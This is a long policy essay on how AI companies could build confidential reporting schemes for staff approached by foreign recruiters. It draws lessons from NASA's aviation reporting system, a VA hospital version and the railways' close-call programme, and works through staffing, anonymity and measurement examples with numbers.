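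A reporting system can win trust at the start without a long record. ASRS exceeded expectations when it had no record, and Denmark's system received almost as many reports a month in its first full year as it averaged later. People trusted ASRS because of NASA and the organisations that recommended it, and Denmark's system because of an act of parliament. A long record also isn't enough by itself, as American Airlines found. People seem to react strongly when somebody breaks a promise, so a company can lose trust much faster than it can earn it.

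### Building trust without a union or a record

An AI company shouldn't expect its record to persuade anyone for years. Suppose it has kept its promises to all $n$ employees who have reported something they could have been punished for. The highest chance of betrayal that still fits this record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

In the running example with invented numbers, the engineer who made the small disclosure will report only if she thinks her chance of dismissal is below 25 per cent. If six people have confessed before her and kept their jobs, the true chance could still be as high as 39 per cent. She would need to know of 11 such cases to be confident that it was below 25 per cent. If two people a year confess, 11 cases would take more than five years to accumulate. Reports of unanswered LinkedIn messages wouldn't help, because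 the company had no reason to punish the people who filed them.

The company therefore needs safeguards that protect the first employee who reports as well as later ones. It can't pass a law like Denmark's, but it can write penalties for breaking its promise into employment contracts. These could entitle an employee to a fixed payment, such as a year's pay including shares, if an independent arbitrator finds that the company dismissed her in breach of the reporting policy. They could also make it serious misconduct for anyone, including an executive, to reveal a reporter's name without authorization.

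Few AI engineers belong to a union, but they could elect two or three colleagues to the panel that decides what happens to people who report. The elected members would need to see every decision about a reporter's job or access, but they would seldom need to know what a recruiter had asked for or which of the reporter's relatives officials had visited. Withholding those details would limit the damage if someone already working for a foreign service won a seat. A reporter should be able to exclude a member she knows too well. The company should also promise not to dismiss members over how they vote, since they depend on the same managers as everyone else.

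Under American labour law, an employer generally can't set up or control a staff committee that negotiates with it about working conditions, which include discipline. A panel that decides cases itself probably carries less legal risk than one that only makes proposals to management, but the company should take legal advice before holding an election.

The elected members also need a way to object that their colleagues will notice. The company could ask them each year to sign a statement that it has kept its promises to everyone who reported. If they refused, staff would know something was wrong without learning any secrets. This would give the elected members some of the power that airline unions get from renewal. But a refusal shouldn't suspend the scheme, because a recruiter won't wait two years while the company and its staff negotiate. The old terms should apply until both sides agree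 on new ones.

Before launching the scheme, the company should show staff a draft and be willing to change it. The organisations that backed ASRS in 1976 asked for only two changes to the database. A company might learn with as little effort that its engineers don't want their own managers on the panel, for example.

Showing staff that their reports are useful is harder. When NASA returned a pilot's dated strip in Reynard's time, it also sent a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest issue of *Callback*, its safety bulletin of extracts from reports. Analysts sometimes added a personal note. By about 2002 NASA was mailing *Callback* to more than 80,000 people. An AI company can send a letter of thanks too, but it cannot publish extracts because they could tip off recruiters.

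The security team could answer every report within a day or two, even if it can only confirm that someone has read the report and say who is handling it and when the reporter will hear more. If the government takes over a case and tells the company nothing, the team should tell the reporter that. Otherwise an engineer who hears nothing for three months may decide that nobody cared.

A bulletin to all staff could describe what the company has changed instead of who approached whom. It could say, "Several people have asked us whether a consultancy was genuine. We will now check any outside client for you within two days." This would tell a recruiter very little, but it would show the researcher whose consultancy has started to drift that others have had the same worry and that it is normal to ask.

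The company should also publish a few figures each year. The number of reports would mean little by itself, for the same reasons that the Air Force can't explain its own decline. Staff would learn more from the number of reporters dismissed and from the company's records of lost and restored access. In a small company, even these figures could identify one person, so it might have to combine two or three years or pool them with other companies' figures. The elected members could check the figures against the panel's decisions, so that staff don't have to rely on the security team's word.

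## What happened when other fields copied the aviation system

NASA has run two copies of ASRS, one for veterans' hospitals and one for railways. As in ASRS, staff reported confidentially to NASA and got back a strip proving they had filed, but the employers, laws and mistakes were different. The hospital version seems to have closed quietly. The railway version still operates, but most of the largest freight companies have not joined.

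### Veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest healthcare system. According to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, the VA asked ASRS staff for advice on patient safety in 1997 and signed an agreement with NASA in May 2000 to create a medical version of ASRS. NASA and the VA launched the Patient Safety Reporting System nationally in April 2002.

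The rules, set out in NASA's *What is the PSRS?*, closely followed those for pilots. Staff picked up a postage-paid form at a nurses' station. NASA excluded criminal acts and judged other intentional unsafe acts case by case. Unlike ASRS, the hospital system accepted reports of serious accidents, including deaths.

A federal law kept lawyers from obtaining the VA's safety data as evidence for a trial. But NASA's description of the rules includes nothing like the FAA's waiver of sanction. A nurse who reported giving the wrong dose could expect her report to stay secret, but if her manager learned of the mistake in some other way, having filed the report apparently didn't protect her from punishment.

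NASA also competed with the VA hospitals' internal reporting system. From 1999, the VA encouraged staff to report to a patient safety manager at their hospital. For more serious reports, the manager assembled a team of about five to seven colleagues, who had 45 days to find the underlying cause and recommend a fix.

For *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004), GAO interviewed 81 randomly chosen doctors and nurses at four VA hospitals. About 78 per cent were familiar with the internal investigations, but only 51 per cent knew they could report confidentially to NASA. The 51 per cent figure is generous because it includes people who recognised the NASA system only after hearing an explanation of it.

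Staff at one of the hospitals had rarely reported close calls, meaning events that could have harmed a patient but didn't. Then its leaders told staff that patient safety was a priority and began giving small rewards for reports. The hospital received 240 reports in the next six months. One nurse reached for liquid Tylenol and found potassium chloride, which can kill, in a nearly identical container in the same drawer. She reported it and received a gift certificate for the cafeteria, and her unit got a plate of cookies. She told the researchers she had reported it because she was a professional, not for the reward. She seems to have been more impressed by a poster that appeared in the hall to warn her colleagues about the two drugs.

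The rewards and the leaders' message came at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Many of the 240 reports may also have been easy ones, but the hospital got them without an independent receiver.

NASA's system offered much less in return. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) compares eight federal systems for tracking harm to patients and describes NASA's as having the least follow-up. People who filed reports got a confirmation in the post. By contrast, when a chief surgeon told the VA's own safety centre that his staff had twice prepared for the wrong patient, the centre called him back within 24 hours with questions and suggestions.

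By December 2020 the VA's internal system held more than a million safety reports and investigations, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *About the National Center for Patient Safety*. Neither the VA nor NASA seems to have published a total for NASA's version or announced that it ended. The VA's website still listed the NASA contract in January 2009, but Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, leaves the hospital system out of a list of programmes modelled on ASRS. NASA still has a web page offering the system to any hospital that makes an arrangement, but the page doesn't mention the VA.

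The VA therefore probably stopped using the outside system between 2009 and 2017. Most likely the internal system had made it redundant, though a budget cut could also explain the change. The same could happen at an AI company that hires an outside receiver. If the company's own security team answers within a day and can check a suspicious consultancy immediately, most staff will report to that team. The outside receiver will mainly help people who are afraid of the security team, and they need to know it exists.

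### How the railways changed the design

American railway workers had more reason than nurses to distrust their employers. Under a 1908 law, a worker injured on the job gets compensation only by negotiating a settlement or proving that the railway was negligent, so each side gains by blaming the other. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, noticed in 2002 that accidents caused by human error hadn't fallen much in a decade, so it decided to try confidential reporting.

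This took a long time to arrange. Railways, unions and officials spent two years negotiating a model agreement, according to Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*. The first railway joined in 2007 and the fourth in 2011. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) that they tested works like this:

1. A worker reports a close call to an independent agency. At first this was the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, and it is now NASA.
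2. Analysts interview the worker, remove identifying details and issue a receipt.
3. They send the edited report to a peer review team at the worker's own railway, made up of managers, union members and an FRA inspector.
4. The team keeps asking why the event happened until it reaches causes that the railway can fix, and then recommends changes.
5. Senior managers decide which changes to make.

C3RS combines NASA's confidentiality with a committee like the ones in the airlines' own programmes, so the committee can investigate a local problem without knowing who reported it. An AI company could borrow this arrangement for mild cases, such as an approach from a suspicious consultancy. The statistics bureau also never emailed reports to the review teams, which instead shipped a laptop back and forth once a month. This precaution would suit a company worried about spies.

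The written agreement matters most to the worker. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) is between a dispatchers' union, the freight railway BNSF and the FRA. BNSF and the FRA together control most of the penalties that a dispatcher fears. BNSF agrees not to discipline people for what they report, and the FRA agrees not to take enforcement action.

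For train drivers, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) also had to change what railways were allowed to do. Its rules normally require a railway to revoke a driver's certificate after certain violations, so a railway that forgave the driver would have broken the law. The FRA used to solve this by granting each railway a waiver. *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors*, an FRA rule published in April 2026, made the protection permanent. An AI company could face a similar conflict if export-control officials required it to cut off an employee it had promised to keep in her job, and only those officials could resolve it.

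A driver who takes a train through a switch set the wrong way and damages the switch can still get protection under some of the agreements if he tells his managers without undue delay and reports to the independent agency. He gets none if a manager was watching, or if the event injured someone, released hazardous material or involved sabotage or another crime. The review team can refuse protection even after NASA has accepted a report, for example if the driver left out that he had been drinking. Refusal requires a consensus that includes any union on the team, and the FRA says it is unusual.

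### Whether it made railways safer

Ranney and colleagues followed each of the first four railways for five years. Derailments fell by between 20 and 41 per cent at three of them, although these falls may not all have been statistically significant. Disciplinary hearings became less common at two, and survey measures of safety culture improved at all four.

At one site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41 per cent, the largest fall. At another, derailments fell by 30 per cent and injuries by 18 per cent in periods when staff used the programme heavily. Heavy use may have made the railway safer, but a good local manager could instead have produced both more reports and fewer derailments. The evaluators also found that the detail in reports mattered more than their number. This is encouraging for AI companies, which can expect few reports of serious approaches.

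A later FRA analysis covers more railways. Accidents per million train miles fell by about 20 per cent at those in the programme and by 3 per cent elsewhere over the same period, according to Kelley (2025), who investigated the programme for the University of Maryland's Howard Center. The railways chose whether to join, and those that did may have been improving anyway. Many of them also carry passengers, while the comparison group includes most of the freight industry. The programme probably helped, but the difference of 17 percentage points is more likely to overstate its effect than to understate it.

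In April 2016 an Amtrak train travelling at 99 miles an hour hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers and injuring 39 other people. Amtrak belonged to the C3RS reporting programme, but its unions had temporarily withdrawn during a contract dispute and after the company introduced a zero-tolerance safety policy. Investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions, many of which involved workers breaking rules. They concluded that an effective reporting programme would have alerted Amtrak's managers, though the managers might not have acted in time. Amtrak's unions, like pilots' unions at several airlines, had left because staff and managers disagreed about punishment.

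### The large freight railways

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, Ohio, and the authorities evacuated homes within a mile. FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting* describes how, under pressure from the government and unions, all seven of the largest US freight railways promised to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). A merger has since reduced the seven to six, which employ about 90 per cent of the country's freight rail workers, and none has fully joined.

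The railways said they wanted changes first. They worried that "repeat offenders" could break the same rule again and again and escape discipline each time by filing a report. Vince Verna, who represented a drivers' union in the negotiations, said railway lobbyists called the programme "get-out-of-jail-free". He told Kelley that they had never produced evidence of anyone abusing it. To get trials started, his union and others still agreed that a worker could receive immunity only twice for certain types of event.

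The railways' concern isn't unreasonable, since the FAA limits its waiver too. If an AI company sets a limit, it should do as the FAA does and limit how many mistakes it forgives, not how many reports a person can file.

The other main complaint was slowness. Union Pacific, which took part in the first trial and then left, told Kelley that waiting for reports to come back from a federal system "removes the immediacy needed" to respond. It prefers its own internal programme. Canadian Pacific, which also left after a trial, asked for more timely information. Delay would do even more harm at an AI company, where a recruiter may get what he wants within days.

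The FRA set up a working group to settle the differences and disbanded it in March 2025, saying it had reached an impasse. Members from the unions, the regulator and a passengers' group blamed the large railways and their lobbyists.

Two of the large railways started trials. BNSF's covered about 650 dispatchers and ended on 30 September 2025 after two extensions failed to produce a new agreement, according to the American Train Dispatchers Association's *C3RS pilot program to end at BNSF, but continue at NS* (2025). Norfolk Southern, which ran the other trial, is the only large freight railway among the 21 members on the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, a list last updated on 24 August 2026. Four years earlier the programme had 23 members out of nearly 800 railways.

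Some workers at these companies didn't trust the trials. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of a large, unnamed freight railway. Reporting varied widely between the terminals, and reports often lacked the detail that the review teams needed. Workers doubted that the railway would protect them from discipline. The trial was due to last only 12 months, and the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so they had reason to think it would drop this one too. The organisers had also introduced the programme over two days, in between jobs, so anyone who was off work or joined later missed the training.

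The evaluators collected their evidence in the first nine months, and trust may have improved after that. Their findings still suggest that an AI company shouldn't launch its reporting scheme as a one-year trial. If the company tests a scheme first, its promises to anyone who reports during the test should still hold after the test ends.

### Copies for security

NASA once considered a version of ASRS for deliberate threats. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ASRS received a growing number of reports about aviation security. NASA found that these reports were extremely sensitive and needed different methods of analysis. Connell writes that the agency proposed a separate Security Incident Reporting System with "more extensive protections". The system doesn't appear in her 2017 list of programmes based on ASRS, so it probably never became established.

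NASA was thus initially inclined to keep security reports separate from safety reports. An AI company may face the same choice if it already has a channel for staff to report concerns about dangerous model behaviour. Many people may need to read those concerns, so the company should keep reports of foreign approaches separate, even if staff submit both through the same form.

Cybersecurity experts have also looked to aviation. In 2018 Jonathan Bair, Steven Bellovin and three colleagues proposed a Cyber Safety Reporting System, modelled on ASRS, which would collect reports from organisations that had narrowly avoided a breach. A 2021 report by Robert Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler examined how cybersecurity could adapt aviation's methods for learning from failure. The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, but it studied major incidents, much as crash investigators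 do, and didn't take confidential reports from individuals. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

### What the lasting systems had in common

| System | Who receives reports | Penalties it can lift | Volume | What the reporter gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | FAA fines and suspensions | About 126,000 a year | Secrecy and a waiver |
| NASA's hospital system | NASA | None mentioned in its rules | No published total | Secrecy and a posted confirmation |
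| The VA's internal system | The employer | The VA calls it non-punitive | More than 1 million by 2020 | A quick reply and sometimes a visible fix |
| C3RS | NASA | Railway discipline, loss of certificate and FRA penalties | About 4,000 a year | Secrecy, job protection and a local fix |

The report volumes for ASRS and C3RS are NASA's own estimates from 2025. Both systems have lasted with NASA as the receiver, and both waive a penalty that staff fear. The VA's internal system lasted without an independent receiver, and its strength seems to have been that staff could see their own hospital respond. NASA's hospital system neither waived a penalty nor let staff see their hospital respond. With so few systems to compare, this pattern could be a coincidence.

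An AI company can lift a penalty that staff fear only if it controls that penalty, whereas in C3RS the railway and its safety regulator both sign the same document. An AI company's scheme would therefore resemble C3RS for mild cases. For an employee who has passed files for months, it would be closer to NASA's hospital system, because it could offer him some secrecy but no protection from prosecution.

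**Responding visibly.** An AI company can meet this condition with quick replies, but not with posters, which would also warn the recruiter.

**Giving staff a voice.** Railway unions argued in 2025 that workers wouldn't trust a programme their union hadn't signed. The FRA agreed that unions strengthen trust but refused to require their signature, because C3RS already operates at some railways where staff have no union. At the Strasburg Rail Road, members of the review team signed the agreement themselves. The FRA also says it won't sign an agreement that gives employees no part in the review team, except with small railways that join through a shared safety institute. The non-union programmes are the best available precedent for AI companies, but although the FRA regards them as successful, it gives no figures on how many reports they receive.

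An independent reporting system also costs more per report in a small field. NASA spends about 3 million dollars a year processing reports for the railway system, C3RS, and about the same on ASRS. That is roughly 750 dollars per railway report and 24 per ASRS report. NASA expects no railway reports to arrive through employers, whereas most ASRS reports do. A shared body for AI companies would be smaller still. If it cost a tenth as much as C3RS and received 300 reports a year, each report would cost 1,000 dollars. The annual total of 300,000 dollars is about what an AI company pays one counterintelligence specialist.

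## Running a scheme at an AI company: a worked example with numbers

Suppose an AI company with 5,000 staff puts all the earlier choices into practice. Most of the numbers in this example are guesses. The company has no union and no agreement with the government. The chief executive has signed the promises on discipline, and employment contracts repeat them. Staff must declare paid outside work, requests for confidential material and offers of payment for it, and they may report anything else. The scheme also covers contractors, including those abroad, because the law firm Steptoe advises companies to train them to report suspicious offers.

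### From the first call to the bulletin

Reports follow one route, although mild ones skip parts of it:

1. The employee contacts a named receiver. Four members of the security team take turns answering a phone day and night, and staff know who they are. Anyone who distrusts security can call an outside ombudsman instead.
2. Before taking any details, the receiver explains who else may have to hear them. Most reports can stay inside the company. The exceptions include rules for people with security clearances, court orders and export violations that the company may decide to disclose. If someone's life is in danger, the receiver will call the police.
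3. The receiver issues a dated receipt and gives immediate advice, which is usually to send nothing and keep every message.
4. The receiver asks whether the employee and her relatives are safe.
5. Security decides whether to change her access, from no change up to removal from sensitive work.
6. If she may have broken a rule, a panel that includes elected colleagues decides whether the company's promises cover her.
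7. The receiver tells her the result, or at least what is happening, within two days.
8. Every three months the company sends all staff a bulletin about what it has changed.

The explanation about the government has to come early because she can't take back what she has told the company. Steptoe also advises companies to decide in advance when to bring in outside lawyers or law enforcement, so that a receiver doesn't have to work this out during a call.

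### A consultancy caught on the first day

*Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), describes a South Korean consulting firm that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for clients it didn't name. The firm turned out to be a front for the Chinese military. Suppose a researcher receives a similar offer on a Tuesday morning, for phone calls about trends in AI training, with the first call that afternoon. She has to declare outside work before starting it, so she calls the scheme's receiver.

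| Time | What happens | What the receiver tells her | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | She asks for advice about an offer | "You've done nothing wrong. From what you've said so far, none of this has to go to the government." | Nobody answers, and she takes the afternoon call |
| 10:10 | She names the firm and gets a receipt | "Tell them your employer checks all outside work and needs two days." | She accuses the firm of spying, and it tries a colleague under another name |
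| 10:20 | The receiver asks about her safety | "We ask everyone this. Has the firm mentioned your family or a meeting abroad?" | The receiver asks only people born in certain countries |
| 10:30 | Her access stays the same | "Asking us about this won't affect your work." | Her manager hears about it and moves her anyway |
| Until Thursday | Security checks the firm and asks other AI companies about it | "You'll hear from me by 10 on Thursday." | The firm is real but won't name its client |
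| Thursday, 10:00 | Security turns the work down | "We couldn't find out who the client is. We aren't calling the firm a front." | She loses the fee, and her colleagues stop asking permission |

Security will often be unable to tell whether the firm is honest. Expert networks, which arrange paid calls between specialists and clients, commonly hide who the client is. NCSC reports that in fiscal 2023 some networks sent defence contractors' staff lists of questions whose answers would have revealed export-controlled or sensitive information. But investors with no interest in espionage use such networks too. The company therefore refuses any work for a client that nobody will name.

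If she would have done ten hours of calls, the rule costs her 3,000 dollars for being honest. Security should approve genuine clients quickly and track how often it refuses, because staff won't declare outside work if it nearly always says no. When it approves a client, it should ask her to report back if anyone requests information beyond the contract or wants to move the conversation off official channels. Both are on NCSC's list of warning signs.

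The panel has nothing to decide in this case, since she broke no rule.

### A threat that follows a small disclosure

Suppose an engineer who builds testing software and has no access to model weights tells a new friend over dinner the approximate size of an unreleased model. Three weeks later, on a Friday evening, her brother phones from abroad. Two officials have visited his shop. They knew the figure, and they said his trading licence would be easier to renew if his sister kept being helpful.

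At 8 p.m. she calls the receiver, who stops her before she reaches the details. He explains who else may have to hear them and offers her a lawyer who represents only her. This warning could frighten her into hanging up, so he keeps it under two minutes and lets her describe the problem as if it had happened to someone else. He also sends her a dated receipt.

By 8.15 he has given her the urgent advice, which is to send nothing, delete nothing and, if the friend calls, neither agree nor refuse. Her most likely mistake is trying to reassure her brother. If she messages him that she has told her employer, anyone who reads his phone will know too.

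The lawyer rings her at 8.30. This works only if the company has already hired a firm that answers on Friday nights. Otherwise she has to choose between waiting until Monday and talking without advice.

At 10 p.m. she tells the receiver the whole story, with her lawyer on the line. He asks whether she feels safe at home, whether the friend knows her address and whether any relatives are about to travel. He tells her the company can't protect her brother. It can pay for a lawyer in his country, but the decision should be hers because hiring one might provoke the officials.

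American authorities can do more about threats from someone inside the United States. NCSC describes a student from China at a Boston music college who stalked and threatened a fellow student over pro-democracy fliers. The threats included reporting her to China's security services so that they could target her family. In April 2024 a court sentenced the stalker to nine months in prison. The engineer's friend may therefore be within reach of the law even though the officials are not.

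At 11 p.m. the head of security puts her under supervised access for 30 days. The receiver tells her that this isn't a punishment, gives her the end date and asks her to come to work on Monday as usual. If someone in security locks her account by mistake over the weekend, her team will ask why, and the friend may hear about it.

On Saturday, with her agreement, her lawyer contacts the FBI. Agents may want her to keep seeing the friend. The receiver tells her that her job doesn't depend on saying yes, and her lawyer should be with her when she answers. She may have to wait, since the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, according to an official quoted by Air University. The company also needs to keep its list of government contacts current. The Trump administration has disbanded a joint strike force on technology theft, and in November 2026 the Justice Department announced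 a new task force on foreign and criminal misuse of advanced AI, according to IANS.

On Monday an investigator writes down what the company's monitoring had recorded about her before Friday evening. Nobody searches her messages until this is done, so that the company can show what it knew before she called. The search could reveal that she sent the friend a document and didn't mention it. The receiver should have warned her on Friday that she could lose the company's protection if she left anything out.

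The panel meets on Wednesday. Its members learn that an employee revealed one figure before she knew who was asking, and reported it within hours of finding out. They don't learn her name, her nationality or anything about her brother. They decide it was an honest mistake, and the receiver tells her so that afternoon. Because a member might still guess who she is, the receiver let her exclude anyone she knew too well before the panel met.

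After that the receiver phones her every week, even if he has no news. Her normal access returns on day 30 unless a second reviewer agrees to extend the supervision. The officials may still refuse to renew her brother's licence. Her family would then be worse off even though the company had kept every promise, and colleagues who heard about it might decide not to report.

### Sixty reports a year

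Suppose staff file 60 reports a year. US defence contractors had 13 incidents per 100 reports in fiscal 2025. At that ratio, about 8 of the 60 reports would concern real attempts to get information, and about 52 would be false alarms.

This is only a rough guide. Officials using other definitions or counting in other years would have found between 5 and 10. Contractors' security staff probably filter out some reports before sending them on, whereas the company counts every call. Foreign services may also target AI staff more heavily than they target the average contractor. Some of the 52 "false alarms" may be real approaches that nobody could confirm.

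| Type of report | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless message, not answered | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Harmless contact that needs checking | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Real approach, caught early | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| Real approach with a disclosure or a threat | 2 | 120 | 240 |
| All reports | 60 | | 472 |

With these invented hours, the work would take about a quarter of one person's year. The company needs four receivers because someone has to answer even at 8 p.m. on a Friday, but they can do other security work between calls. This is a small commitment compared with Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring in 2026.

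False alarms make up 87 per cent of the reports but only 24 per cent of the work. If the bulletin prompted staff to forward another 120 harmless messages, the workload would rise by a quarter, to 592 hours, and the share of reports that concern real approaches would fall from 13 to 4 per cent. A manager who judged the scheme by that share would think it had got much worse, although the extra messages had taken only 120 hours to handle and staff had got used to calling.

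Small counts also fluctuate by chance. If the company averages 8 real cases a year, it will see between 3 and 14 in nearly all years, even if neither the recruiters nor the staff change their behaviour.

### One person behind a short description

Suppose someone drafts this sentence for the bulletin: "A researcher from country X on team Y told us that officials had visited a relative." Even without a name, it could identify the researcher. Of the company's 5,000 staff, 1,000 are researchers, 1 in 100 researchers comes from country X, and team Y has 20 researchers.

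| Description | How many staff fit it |
|---|---|
| A member of staff | 5,000 |
| A researcher | 1,000 |
| A researcher from country X | 10 |
| A researcher from country X on team Y | Probably 1 |

At least one person on the team fits, because she made the report. If nationalities are spread evenly across teams, the chance that none of the other 19 researchers comes from country X is

$$(1 - 0.01)^{19} \approx 0.83$$

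So there is an 83 per cent chance that everyone on her team can work out who she is. If a tenth of researchers came from country X, about three people on the team would fit the description on average, but her colleagues might still identify her by remembering which of the three left early on Friday looking upset.

Deleting the country leaves 20 candidates, and deleting the team leaves 10. Either deletion helps only if the missing detail doesn't appear somewhere else. If the team appears in the bulletin and the country appears in the annual figures, a reader can combine them. A reader can also work out the country by subtraction. If the company publishes a total of 12 reports about relatives and says that 11 came from people with family in countries other than X, the remaining one must have come from someone with family in X.

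One person should therefore check each publication against all the earlier ones. The company could also require that everything it has ever published about a case fit at least 50 employees. It would do better to leave out the case of the engineer with the brother and announce a service instead: "If officials contact your relatives abroad, we will pay for a lawyer who represents only you." The announcement would be useful to everyone in her position without revealing that anyone has asked for help.

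### How hospitals found out what they were missing

An AI company can't tell from a count of reports how many approaches went unreported. Hospitals have the same problem with harm to patients, but the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice used medical records to check how much went unreported.

For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), reviewers identified cases of harm among patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were insured by Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older Americans. They then asked the hospitals for the matching incident reports. All 189 hospitals surveyed had systems for reporting harm, but HHS OIG estimated that these had captured only 14 per cent of the cases.

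Fear doesn't seem to have been the main reason cases went unreported. According to hospital administrators, in 61 per cent of the cases, staff hadn't thought a report was needed. Another 25 per cent were of a kind staff commonly reported but hadn't on that occasion. So in about seven out of ten unreported cases, staff apparently didn't realise there was anything to report. Administrators may not know, or want to admit, when their staff are afraid, but the gap is large.

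HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49 per cent of 266 cases, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. That leaves 94 cases, or 35 per cent, that hospitals captured.

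The 2012 study counted incident reports, while the later one also counted cases that hospitals found by other means. Hospitals found most of the 94 by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* treats the later result as an improvement on 2012, but hospitals may have become better at detecting harm without their staff reporting any more of it.

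Staff again often failed to recognise what they should report. They didn't count 46 per cent of the missed cases as harm, often because their hospital defined it narrowly. In another 20 per cent, they couldn't distinguish the harm from the patient's illness, according to TechTarget. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, so an AI company shouldn't assume that its staff will report the serious approaches and miss only the trivial ones.

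Some employees don't report approaches because they are afraid, and they need better promises that they won't be punished. Others, such as an engineer who doesn't realise that a friendly consultant might be a recruiter, need examples of what to report. The company has to find out how many employees are in each group.

Hospitals also failed to act on many of the cases they captured. Inspectors could tell what happened next in 48 of them. Hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11, Fierce Healthcare reports. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had passed on only 5 of the 15 captured cases they were supposed to report to the authorities. An AI company should therefore record what it did after each report as well as how many it received.

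### Measuring a scheme without medical records

An AI company has no complete list of foreign approaches to compare its reports with, so it has to create a comparison. It could ask for volunteers who agree to receive a fake approach at some point in the next year. Suppose it sends each of 100 volunteers an invitation from a made-up consultancy, and 30 report it. The true reporting rate among volunteers is then probably between 22 and 40 per cent. If 45 out of 100 report the next year, the rate has probably risen. With only 20 invitations a year, a rise from 6 reports to 9 could easily be due to chance.

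Volunteers know that a test is coming, so they will probably report more often than other staff. The company can't decently fake a romance or a threat to someone's brother, even with consent, so the test covers only mild cases. The company should keep individual results from managers. When someone reports a fake, the receiver should tell them the same day. Staff also need to know that only a receiver can confirm a test. Otherwise, a recruiter who senses suspicion can claim that company security sent him.

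The company can also use reports from outsiders to estimate how many approaches its staff report. Suppose the FBI and other AI companies tell it about five approaches to its staff, and two of the five employees had already reported theirs. That suggests a reporting rate of 40 per cent, so if staff reports uncovered 8 real approaches that year, the true total would be about 20. But two out of five is consistent with a true rate from 5 to 85 per cent, so the company would need to collect such cases for years to narrow that range.

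A company should look closely at any case it didn't hear about from its own staff. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The Justice Department said he stole more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure for China's benefit, according to IANS. After a case like that, a company should ask whether any of the thief's colleagues noticed something odd and, if so, why they didn't mention it.

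The average time between first contact and report is useful too, but it can mislead. It rises when an employee who has been entangled for two years finally comes forward, even though that report is a major success for the scheme. The company should also record how many people report before they have given anything away.

An anonymous survey could describe the five cases and ask staff which they would report. If 80 per cent of American employees said they would report a visit to a relative, compared with 50 per cent of those from country X, the scheme would be failing the people most likely to need it, however many reports it received in total. People don't always do under pressure what they say in a survey, but a gap that large would be hard to dismiss. An outside firm should hold the answers and combine small nationality groups, for the same reason that the bulletin leaves out countries.

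### Signs of failure

Suppose a quarter of the 5,000 staff grew up abroad, and officials put pressure on the relatives of 1 in 250 of them each year. If 40 per cent of the five employees affected would report it, the company should expect two reports a year. It would have a 14 per cent chance of receiving none in a given year, but only a 2 per cent chance in two years. A long period without reports is therefore a good reason to run the survey and to ask the elected panel members what they have heard. It doesn't prove that people are hiding something, because the rate of 1 in 250 is a guess.

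**False reports meant to damage a colleague** may come from a jealous rival or a foreign service. Warning signs include several reports about one person just before a promotion, and reports that describe where someone comes from instead of what they did. Security shouldn't question or restrict a colleague based on one report that it can't check. The company should discipline people who knowingly lie, but not people who turn out to be wrong, because then honest staff will stop reporting.

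**Reporters who leave within a year.** If 15 per cent of the company's staff leave in a normal year, about 9 of the 60 reporters will leave for ordinary reasons. If 15 of them leave, something is probably wrong. But most of the 60 only forwarded a strange message, so whether they stay or leave is weak evidence of how the company treats people in trouble. Of the 8 involved in real approaches, about one would normally leave. Three or more would leave by chance about one year in ten, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the company treated them badly. The ombudsman should talk to every reporter who leaves and ask whether the report had anything to do with it.
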